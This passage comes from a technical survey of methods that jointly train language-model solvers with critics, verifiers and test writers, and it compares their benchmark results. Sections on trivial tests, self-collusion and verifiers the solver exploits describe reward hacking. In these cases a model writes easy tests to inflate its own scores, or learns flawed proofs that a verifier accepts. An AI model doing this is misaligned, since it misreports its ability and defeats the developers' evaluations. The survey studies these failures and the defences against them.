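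UTRL's test writer receives only the task. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also gives its test writer the solver's program, so that it can look for that program's weaknesses. In one example, the solver had to write a program that finds every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to zero. Its program passed the human-written tests but sometimes returned the same set more than once. After training, the test writer produced inputs with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the fault.

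Code-A1 splits the test writer's reward equally between validity and difficulty. At first, difficulty is the share of new tests that the solver's program fails. Once the system has stored tests that the solver failed earlier, difficulty depends on whether the new tests are harder to pass than the stored ones.

The gains for the solver were small. Across three model sizes, solvers trained with Code-A1 scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher on average than solvers trained on human-written tests, and 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than a version in which one model wrote both the code and the tests. Code-A1's practical advantage is that it needs no human-written tests, though it does need a reference program for each task.

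### DeepSeekMath-V2: a check on the verifier

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than programs or final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians graded sample proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was

**R = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|**

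provided that it kept to the required format. But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score for the wrong reason. If the expert's score is 0, a verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if it has invented the error that it describes.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. If the verifier invents an error and the meta-verifier grades its analysis 0, the verifier earns nothing, however accurate its score. The meta-verifier's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier's grades were also used in the training reward, part of this rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to grade highly.

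The solver writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward. The remaining 0.24 depends on whether the solver's assessment matches the verifier's score and describes real problems. A solver that rates a worthless proof as perfect earns 0, while one that identifies the proof's faults accurately earns up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the solver earns the most by fixing faults before submitting the proof. Shao and colleagues rewarded accurate self-assessment because they had observed that solvers tended to rate their own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

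Expert graders found that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its search for proofs used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The results therefore don't show how much of the success came from joint training and how much from the search.

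### Tests that repeat the solver's mistake

Joint training works only as well as its reference data, and the five methods use different kinds:

| Method | What the partner earns reward for | What the solver earns reward for | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Separating right programs from wrong ones | Passing ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests |
| RL Tango | Accurate final verdicts, correct format | Right answers, approved steps | Final answers |
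| UTRL | Valid tests that the solver fails | Passing valid generated tests | Reference programs |
| Code-A1 | Valid tests that the solver fails | Passing generated and stored tests | Reference programs |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Scores that match the experts', real problems | High-scoring proofs, honest self-assessment | Expert grades, later automatic labels |

The reference data matter most when the solver and its partner make the same mistake about a task. Suppose the task is to find words of at most five letters, but the model treats this as fewer than five. Its programs then leave out five-letter words, and so do the expected outputs in its tests, so wrong programs pass and correct ones fail. Using two separate models may not help much if both start from the same model, as in UTRL and Code-A1.

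CURE gives such tests a negative reward, UTRL discards them, and Code-A1 replaces the expected output with the reference program's. A wrong program that passes an incorrect test usually contains the same mistake the test writer made, so how often this happens is a rough measure of the problem. In CURE's experiments, wrong programs passed incorrect tests 9.1% of the time after 100 training steps with its reward, compared with 14.7% with a simpler reward that gave each test 1 if all correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise.

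Some methods use no reference for the expected outputs. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing test inputs, and the method selects programs for further training based on how they behave on those inputs. *CoSPlay* (2026) doesn't train a model. It has programs and tests evaluate one another while the system is in use, and includes a step to break misleading links between the two. Disagreement between programs gives both methods some information, but neither has independent evidence to expose a mistake that nearly all the programs share.

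### Trivial tests

A correct test can still fail to catch wrong programs. For example, almost any sorting program will return the right answer for the list [1]. If the reward measures only whether tests are correct, such tests are the safest choice. In CURE's experiment, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time with the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% with the full reward.

UTRL's validity reward also sets a minimum number of tests, so the test writer can't earn a high reward by writing one easy test and stopping. With a minimum of ten, a single valid test earns 0.1 instead of 1.

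In *Code-A1*, when the test writer was rewarded only for validity, it produced trivial tests and the solver's rewards were too high to be informative. When it was rewarded only for difficulty, training became unstable. The researchers scored the test writer by multiplying the share of its tests that were correct by the share of planted bugs that the tests caught. The score was 3.94% with difficulty alone and 7.14% when validity and difficulty had equal weight.

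They also removed parts of the method for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Solver's average accuracy (%) | Quality of the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Test writer can't see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Test writer doesn't predict the output | 56.59 | 2.43 |
| No stored tests | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 6.76 |

When the reference program, rather than the test writer, supplied the tests' expected outputs, the solver did almost as well. But the test writer became much worse at writing complete tests by itself, which matters if it will later work without reference programs.

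Another risk is that a model that sees its own programs and writes the tests that score them could write easy tests to raise their scores. *Code-A1* calls this self-collusion and prevents it by using separate models to write programs and tests, but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The table suggests that separation brings little benefit unless the test writer can also see the program. Without that access, two models (55.00%) did no better than one (55.88%). CURE instead rewards programs only for passing ground-truth tests, so easy generated tests can't raise their scores.

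Another option is to train for validity first. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains the model first to write tests that agree with a reference solution, then to write tests that expose plausible but wrong programs. Critique-RL similarly trains verdicts before advice.

### Verifiers that the solver exploits

A solver trained on a verifier's scores learns to produce whatever the verifier approves. Suppose a solver's attempts to prove a difficult theorem correctly succeed 10% of the time, but the verifier accepts a certain kind of plausible, flawed proof 30% of the time. The flawed proof then earns three times as much reward on average, so training makes it more common. Averaging the verifier's scores doesn't remove this error because it is consistent, as with RCO's judges.

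RL Tango limits this risk by always rewarding the right final answer and reducing the weight of the step labels over time. It also divides each label by the number of steps, so the solver can't get more reward by splitting its work into many easy steps. *RL Tango* argues that its verifier is harder to exploit because it writes out its judgements and samples them with some randomness, but randomness doesn't remove an error the verifier makes consistently.

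DeepSeekMath-V2's solver could more easily learn to fool its verifier because it gets no separate reward for reaching a known right answer. The meta-verifier helps guard against errors the verifier invents, but when the system labels new proofs, it reviews only analyses that report problems, so it can't catch errors the verifier missed. The expert grading of competition proofs is therefore the most convincing evidence that the solver didn't simply learn to fool the verifier.

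### One side outpacing the other

Early in RL Tango's training, most of the solver's answers were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. To counter this, the method weights verdicts on right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of how common each kind is. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verdict on a right one counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one. Wrong solutions still have three times as much total weight, so the weighting reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The verifier also trains alone for the first 40 steps, then makes one update for every three by the solver.

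A smaller experiment compared training only the solver, only the verifier, and both. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of several words, a task where a program could check every step of the solution. With a fixed verifier, the solver made no progress for the first 20 training steps and ended below a solver trained without any verifier. With a fixed solver, the verifier improved at first and then stopped. Training both gave the best results. The fixed verifier, like ECHO's fixed critic, was inaccurate from the start, so this doesn't show that a good verifier has to keep learning.

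UTRL trains its solver and test writer in turns, which makes it easy to see which is ahead. The test writer's discrimination reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first round. It fell to 0.375 after the solver trained against the tests, because the solver's programs became harder to fault. A second round of training for the test writer raised the reward to 0.447 and produced better tests for choosing programs, but a third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger test writer could keep improving for longer.

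A solver can also start repeating old mistakes as it adapts to new tests. Code-A1 therefore stores the tests that the solver has failed, includes them in later rewards and removes them once the solver passes them. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Without the stored tests, the solver's accuracy fell by three points on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, but rose by 0.6 points on MBPP+.

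When the verifier falls behind, it needs new labelled examples of the errors it misses. DeepSeekMath-V2 creates them by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check any problems it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

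Repetition helps because a verifier that detects an error 20% of the time has only a 3% chance of missing it in all of 16 independent analyses. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, the process labels proofs containing it as correct however often it runs, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

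## How can one tell whether a critic is good?

A verifier only judges work, so developers can score it by whether its verdicts are correct. Because a critic also gives advice, they can also score it by whether the solver's work improves, and the two measures often give different results.

### Better verdicts without better revisions

Xie and colleagues measured both verdicts and revisions for CTRL's critics on CodeContests. They scored verdicts by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect programs. Supervised fine-tuning raised macro F1 from 61.19 to 68.55 but didn't help the solver, whose accuracy after revision stayed at 8.36%. Reinforcement learning then raised that accuracy to 11.76%, while macro F1 rose only to 69.10.

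The two halves of the macro score show what changed. The paper gives the higher F1 in each pair to the passing programs, but the labels must be the wrong way round if only 7.88% of the programs passed, as in the main test. With the labels exchanged, the scores imply roughly these verdicts:

| Critic | All verdicts right (%) | Right programs approved (%) | Wrong programs rejected (%) | Solver's accuracy after revision (%) |
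|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80 | 66 | 81 | 8.36 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92 | 37 | 96 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88 | 63 | 90 | 11.76 |

A critic that rejected every program would also be right 92% of the time, because 92% of the programs are wrong. The supervised critic came close to this. It rejected about 63% of the correct programs, and the solver broke 38% of all correct programs. After reinforcement learning, those figures fell to about 37% and 11%. If the solver revised only the programs the critic rejected, training roughly halved both the number of false rejections and the chance that each one led the solver to break a correct program. These estimates are rough, since each run had only about 13 correct programs, but they show why a critic can become more useful while its overall accuracy falls.

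Xie and colleagues also tested their critic's verdicts on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers to a question. The critic wrote several critiques of each answer and chose the answer it called "Correct" more often. It picked the better answer 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is close to the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, and the questions covered much more than programming. But a critic that rejects nearly everything can still do well on this test if it rejects the worse answer slightly more often. The test also involves no revision, so it doesn't measure whether the critic's advice is useful.

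RefCritic shows the same gap in mathematics. Its supervised critics' verdicts improved by almost 29 points, while the solver gained half a point. In a preliminary test with the stronger of the two solvers, Tang and colleagues found that supervised training raised verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, but the solver was less accurate after revising with the supervised critic's feedback (51.4%) than after self-critique (52.1%). In their main results on the same benchmark, however, the supervised critic was ahead by 51.3% to 50.0%, so the apparent harm was probably noise.

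### Can one round predict several?

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state is whether the program is right. Let a(t) be the accuracy after t rounds, k the probability that a right program stays right and f the probability that a wrong one gets fixed. Then

**a(t + 1) = a(t) × k + (1 − a(t)) × f**

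If k and f stay constant across rounds, accuracy approaches f / (f + 1 − k), and each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by k − f.

CTRL's published correction and regression rates need converting because the paper defines them as shares of the initially wrong or initially right programs, but they add up to the reported accuracy only as shares of all problems. Of all problems, 92.12% started wrong and 4.73% were corrected, which gives f = 5.1%. The other 7.88% started right and 0.85% regressed, which gives k = 89.2%. In a simulation, Xie and colleagues had assumed k = 90% and f = 30% for a strong critic, and k = 70% and f = 15% for a weak one. Their trained critic therefore keeps right programs right about as often as the simulated strong critic, but it fixes wrong ones only about a third as often as the weak one.

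The model fits the first round by construction and then becomes too optimistic:

| Rounds | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 11.76 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 14.18 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 15.15 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 16.24 |

In the long run it predicts 32%, which the measured curve shows no sign of reaching.

The main reason is probably that problems differ in difficulty. The solver repairs the easy programs in the first round, and those that remain are harder than average, so f falls. A simple model in which about 10% of all problems have a 46% chance of repair in each round, and the rest have none, fits much better than the Markov model. With these two numbers chosen to match the first two rounds, it predicts total corrections of 8.6% after three rounds and 9.8% after five, compared with the measured 8.12% and 9.21%. The Markov model predicts 17% after five.

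CTRL also stops revising a program once the critic approves it, so later rounds can't break a correct program that has been approved. The model instead exposes correct programs to the same risk in every round, and by round five it predicts regressions of 3.1%, compared with a measured 0.85%. Stopping leaves approved wrong programs uncorrected too, but at the rejection rates estimated above, the critic approves only about a tenth of wrong programs in the first round, too few to explain the shortfall in corrections by itself.

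Results from a single round of feedback don't reliably predict how a longer loop will perform. Developers who plan to use five rounds should test all five and report corrections and regressions after each.

### What the benchmarks score

CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark, asks a model to analyse a solution and give a verdict, and counts the critique as good if the verdict is right. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from RefCritic's) tested this method by having Qwen2.5-72B criticise solutions to 100 competition problems and graduate students check the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis. About a third of the critiques that CriticBench would have accepted were therefore bad. A typical one correctly calls a solution wrong but blames the wrong step.

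The students also rated 14.6% of the critiques as good despite a wrong verdict, but this mostly reflects what they were asked to check rather than a further failure of the shortcut. When the verdict was wrong, they checked only whether the analysis contradicted it, so a critique that wrongly rejected a correct solution passed if its analysis was consistent with that verdict.

*RealCritic* introduces a benchmark of 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, about half of them right. The model under test critiques each solution and then writes a corrected one, and its score is the share of corrected solutions that are right. A model that left every solution unchanged would score about 50%. The best of six models from 2024, o1-mini, scored 65.6%, and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, so they broke more solutions than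 they fixed.

This measures usefulness more directly than a verdict does, but the critic writes the correction itself, so a model that ignores the first solution and solves the problem afresh can score well without giving useful advice. *RealCritic* includes an automatic check for this behaviour but doesn't enforce it, because a manual review of 100 critiques found that 98% followed the required procedure. That review could show whether the text looked like a critique followed by a correction, but not whether the critique had influenced the answer.

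ProcessBench tests the diagnosis. The critic has to find the step where a solution goes wrong, or recognise that no step does. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong and right solutions, which punishes one-sided critics: 80% on one kind and 40% on the other gives 53, not 60. Tang and colleagues report ProcessBench scores for RefCritic alongside results after revision. In the table, each critic advises the model from which it started, and the last three columns show the solver's gain over its first attempts:

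| Critic | ProcessBench | AIME25 (points) | AIME24 (points) | OlympiadBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 49.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RefCritic from Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0 | +6.8 | +9.3 | +9.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 68.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
| RefCritic from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.1 | +7.2 | +5.2 | +2.6 |

For each solver, the critic that locates errors better also helps more, but this doesn't hold across solvers. The two critics in the middle are almost equally good at finding errors, yet one adds 7 to 10 points and the other 1 to 3. The stronger solver has fewer mistakes left to fix, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it still got half of AIME25 wrong.

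Even with the same solver, ranking critics by how well they judge solutions can also give a different order from ranking them by how well the solver does with their feedback, as happened with CTRL's supervised critic. In Xi and colleagues' ablations on MATH, the critic trained only on verdicts judged slightly better than the one whose second training stage rewarded only the revision, but the solver did worse with the first critic's feedback.

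Even two correction scores can rank models differently. On *RealCritic*'s balanced set of right and wrong solutions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 55.8%, below Qwen2.5-72B at 57.2% and that model's mathematical version at 58.7%. On a separate set of only wrong solutions, Llama came first with 41.5%, while the other two scored 39.7% and 37.5%. Llama was the best of the three at fixing errors, but it apparently also spoiled the most right answers. The better critic therefore depends on how often the solver is wrong, so developers should test critics on a representative sample of the solver's attempts.

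### How much depends on the solver?

A correction score also measures how well the solver uses feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated that ability by making the feedback perfect. Nineteen models wrote short texts under rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

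With complete and correct feedback, average success still ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3-1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Model size explained only part of the range, since Llama-3.1-8B (75.8%) did better than Qwen3-32B (56.0%). Differences in the first drafts weren't the cause, because when Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same drafts on the word-count task, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%.

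Solvers fail to benefit from feedback in several ways. In *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them and judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same program. Some revisions addressed all of the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

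Comparisons between critics need the same solver and the same first attempts. A solver that ignores feedback makes all critics look equally useless. Running the solver with perfect feedback, as Paul and colleagues did for REFINER, shows how much room there is for a better critic.

### What else can raise the score?

**A second try.** A solver that tries again may succeed without any advice. Yen and colleagues tested five current models on tasks that require specialist knowledge, each graded against a list of requirements. They took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best of up to four later attempts met:

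| What the solver received | Failed requirements met later (%) |
|---|---|
| The task again, with no earlier attempt | 36.5 |
| Its earlier attempts and the news that they had failed | 34.4 |
| Critiques from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8 |
| Critiques from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8 |

A critic without the criteria appears to repair over a third of the faults when the revision is compared only with the first attempt, but it adds 0.3 points over a fresh try. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with the critic than without it, at 26.0% compared with 37.2%. These critics had no special training, and each model attempted only 30 tasks, but comparing only with the first attempt can overstate the value of trained critics too.

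The control is to let the solver try again without a critique, both from scratch and with its earlier attempt in view. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) shows that this control can reverse a conclusion. A judge model preferred responses revised with a user's feedback to responses written in one pass, but it preferred a second pass without the feedback to one with it. But in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a self-critique before each revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 55.6% to 58.0%, or 12 more problems. Kim and colleagues' control, a critique written for a different response, is stricter because it keeps the length and tone of the feedback and removes only its relevance.

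**The news that the attempt is wrong.** Some solvers need little more than this. Yen and colleagues compared three conditions on 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, with up to five attempts in each:

| Solver | Independent attempts (%) | Told only that the program failed (%) | Shown failed tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
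| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

To measure what a critic's advice adds, developers can delete everything except the verdict and run the solver again. When told only that its program had failed, Sonnet got 42% of the benefit it got from seeing the failed tests, while Qwen3 Coder Flash gained nothing. Developers should use the critic's own verdicts, including the wrong ones. In Yen and colleagues' tests, the grader supplied the verdict and ended the run at the first success, so the solver could never change a right answer to a wrong one. A critic that has to decide when to stop won't do as well.

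**Information from the answer key.** In Yen and colleagues' test, a critic given the grading criteria doubled the repair rate, but much of that gain may come from passing the criteria on to the solver. To check this, one can give the criteria directly to the solver, as with ECHO. If a critic can work out the answer itself, the earlier tests for solution handover apply, starting with how well it scores when it solves the problems alone.

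**Extra computation.** As with CTRL, the control is a set of independent attempts that use the same total number of tokens. With RefCritic's weaker solver, one critique and one revision led to 21.2% on AIME25, while Tang and colleagues got 19.2% from a majority vote over eight independent attempts. With the stronger solver, the vote did better, with 61.6% against 56.3% after revision. Eight attempts may use more tokens than an attempt, a critique and a revision, although this critic's outputs averaged 8,000 tokens.

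For programs, where a majority vote isn't practical, developers can use the same amount of computation to generate independent attempts and submit one that the critic approves. This also separates the critic's skill at choosing from its skill at advising.

### A minimal report

To tell how much training improved a critic, developers also need to compare it with the same model before training. In *ToolRM* (2025), a trained critic raised a solver's accuracy at calling software functions by 11.4 points over no critic, but only 2.0 of those points came from training, because the untrained model was already a useful critic. The trained critic was also cheaper to run, since its outputs were about a third as long.

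The table lists the runs that a convincing evaluation needs, with CTRL's one-round results on CodeContests as an example:

| Run | What comparison with the trained critic shows | CTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | Total improvement | 7.88 |
| Second try without a critique | Value of the critique as a whole | Not reported |
| Critic's verdict only | Value of the advice | Not reported |
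| Untrained critic | Effect of training | 8.36 |
| Trained critic | – | 11.76 |
| Trained critic solving the problems alone | Possible copying | Not reported |
| Independent attempts with equal computation | Whether the critic is worth its cost | Not reported |

CTRL lacks a second-try comparison, so part of its gain over 7.88% could come from the solver's switch to deterministic revisions. The switch can't explain the gain over the untrained critic, because revisions with that critic used the same procedure.

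For each run with a critic, evaluators should report the correction and regression rates, and the shares of right attempts the critic approved and wrong attempts it rejected. A single F1 score does not distinguish a careful critic from one that rejects nearly everything. Evaluators should also state how much of the earlier conversation the solver sees. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, fell by 14.4 points, while coding results hardly changed.

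The number of problems limits how small a difference any of these comparisons can detect. In Yen and colleagues' test on specialist tasks, telling the solver that it had failed scored 2.1 points worse than an independent retry, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points worse to 5.8 points better. That interval is 17.3 points wide, and many of the gains from training critics are smaller than that. Running the same problems several times reduces the effect of luck on the results, but only adding more problems can show whether a gain would hold on others.

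## How do these critics compare with critics trained on human critique labels?

People can label critiques by writing examples for a critic to imitate, rating critiques that a model has written, or marking the errors that a good critique should mention. Two projects from 2023 and 2024 used all three methods. In most recent work, a stronger model supplies the labels, so comparisons between critics trained on labels and critics trained on outcomes rarely test human labels.

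### Shepherd: imitating critiques from people

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023; a different team from CURE's) trained *Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter critic, by supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of human critique. They took the first kind from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, treating a post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to the comment as the critique. To separate real critiques from jokes and side remarks, they looked for phrases such as "that's right" or "incorrect", and for replies that were followed by an edit to the answer. A reply that called an answer wrong also needed more votes than the answer. An edit is a simple outcome signal, but it doesn't show that the answer improved.

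For the second kind, paid expert reviewers who could see the correct answer criticised flawed answers. In one example, the reviewer noticed that a recipe for clay called for "baking power" where it needed baking soda. The supplier quoted $8 per critique, and 1,317 critiques passed quality checks, so those alone cost about $10,500.

With GPT-4 as the judge, Shepherd's average win rates against other models ranged from 53% to 87%, and human judges rated it about as good as ChatGPT. But both tests compared the critiques themselves, so they don't show whether a solver would do better with Shepherd's critiques.

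### CriticGPT: inserted bugs and human ratings

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to help people review code. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
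2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug.
3. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it catches the inserted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it includes invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
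5. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model rates highly.

CriticGPT is also trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike CTRL's reward, its reward predicts what a person would think of the critique and doesn't depend on any revision.

The inserted bugs make the ratings more reliable. Contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim about unaltered code, or may overlook the same problem as the critic. When they know about one serious bug, they can at least tell which critiques found it. McAleese and colleagues reported that contractors agreed with one another more often in this case. Critics trained without altered code did much worse in automated evaluations. However, bugs inserted by people differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

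Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. McAleese and colleagues estimate from a rough extrapolation that an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also made more false or trivial complaints. The researchers control this balance by sampling 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

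**predicted rating + w × number of comments**

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0, and one with four comments has a rating of 0.6. Adding w = 0.1 per comment gives totals of 1.2 and 1.0, so the shorter critique scores higher. With w = 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, and the longer one scores higher. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between false complaints and missed bugs is best for their purpose. An outcome reward sets this balance automatically for the solver used in training, because the reward falls when the solver acts on a false complaint and breaks something, or when the critique misses a bug the solver could have fixed.

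### Labels from a stronger model

A million human critiques at $8 each would cost $8 million, but a language model can write them far more cheaply. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on about 1.18 million examples labelled by GPT-5. The critic has two parts, both trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The first lists criteria for a particular answer, about eight on average. The second takes one criterion and produces a score from 0 to 5, a reason for the score, a suggested change and a rewritten answer. To remove unreliable labels, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each answer, and kept only examples where all three models gave the same score.

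CriticGen's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the reference scores, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5. The reference scores are GPT-5's own after filtering, and CriticGen was trained on many similar scores, so its higher correlation doesn't make it a better judge than GPT-5. CriticGen's rewrites improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% unchanged and made 6.7% worse, according to GPT-5, which compared the two versions on one criterion at a time. Because CriticGen rewrites the answers itself, these figures don't show how useful its suggestions would be to another model.

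*Steer, Don't Solve* tests critics that are trained on critique labels and paired with separate solvers. Claude Opus 4.6 read the runs of two coding agents on 500 training tasks and wrote a critique every five steps. In each critique, it checked the run for 12 types of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, then gave a sentence or two of general guidance. Critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to imitate these critiques.

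The critic trained by imitation alone wrote much worse critiques than Opus. A different judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 67% of a sample of Opus's critiques as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the trained critic's. Another 53% of the trained critic's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong next steps. The researchers therefore added a second training stage for the smaller critic. It wrote ten critiques at each point, Opus picked the best and worst by correctness and clarity, and the researchers used DPO to train the critic to prefer the best one.

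The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real Python projects:

| Coding agent | No critic (%) | Untrained 4B (%) | 4B, imitation (%) | 4B, imitation and DPO (%) | 8B, imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
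| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The best trained critic for each agent added between 5.6 and 16.0 points. These gains are slightly overstated because each is the better of two results, one with critiques every five steps and one with critiques every ten. The two training stages together added 4.2 to 18.0 points over the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, so most of the benefit usually came from training.

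Some of the gain came from getting agents to submit a patch, which the critic is instructed to recommend as the step limit approaches. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36.0% of its runs without a critic and in 83.4% with the 8-billion-parameter critic, although the share of submitted patches that worked fell from 60% to 45%. But GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini still gained 14.4 and 10.4 points, even though they already submitted patches in nearly all their runs.

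Neither training stage depends on whether the agent solved the task. The researchers kept critiques from failed runs because they think success depends more on the agent than on the critic. Outcome training has the same problem, so it compares several critiques of the same situation to try to separate the critic's influence from the agent's.

### Agent-RRM and Caddie

The nearest direct comparison of label training and outcome training is between Caddie and Agent-RRM. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Agent-RRM from Qwen3-8B in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*. It reads an agent's finished attempt and writes an analysis, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled attempts made by several agents. The researchers trained Agent-RRM on 28,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning and on another 90,000 with GRPO.

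Agent-RRM works well in its intended role. When a frozen Qwen3-8B retried tasks using Agent-RRM's critiques, its accuracy rose on all 12 benchmarks. For example, it rose from 52.0% to 61.0% on HotPotQA and from 21.4% to 25.2% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Part of these gains may come from having a second try, since the comparison is with first attempts.

Polezhaev and colleagues instead let agents consult Agent-RRM in the middle of a task, as they do with Caddie. They used simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and DeepDive, a set of web-research questions. Neither critic had trained on these tasks. The success rates below are for the Caddie critic trained on Wikipedia searches:

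| Solver | Tasks | No critic (%) | Agent-RRM (%) | Caddie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40 retail | 44.69 | 40.63 | 48.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 airline | 31.25 | 33.75 | 36.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 DeepDive | 26.95 | 29.30 | 34.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40 retail | 50.31 | 44.06 | 58.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 airline | 74.38 | 49.38 | 78.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 DeepDive | 48.83 | 48.44 | 49.80 |

Caddie scored higher in all six cases, but the comparison is uneven because Agent-RRM learned to assess finished attempts, and its critiques often focus on earlier steps. In one retail conversation, the customer had withdrawn two exchange requests and wanted to return an item instead. Agent-RRM reviewed the earlier exchange plan, praised the agent's lookups and found no serious problem. The agent then exchanged a lamp, which made the return impossible. Caddie told the agent to process the return. Agent-RRM's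 critique might have been a reasonable review of the earlier steps, but the agent needed guidance on its next step.

The retail results also come from only 40 tasks, so Caddie's leads of 8 and 14 points equal about three and six tasks. Polezhaev and colleagues ran each task eight times, and their standard errors here, 1 to 2.5 points, cover variation between those runs but not the choice of tasks. Their other Caddie critic, trained on supplied passages, led Agent-RRM on retail tasks by only 4.4 points with Qwen3-4B but by 15 points with the larger solver.

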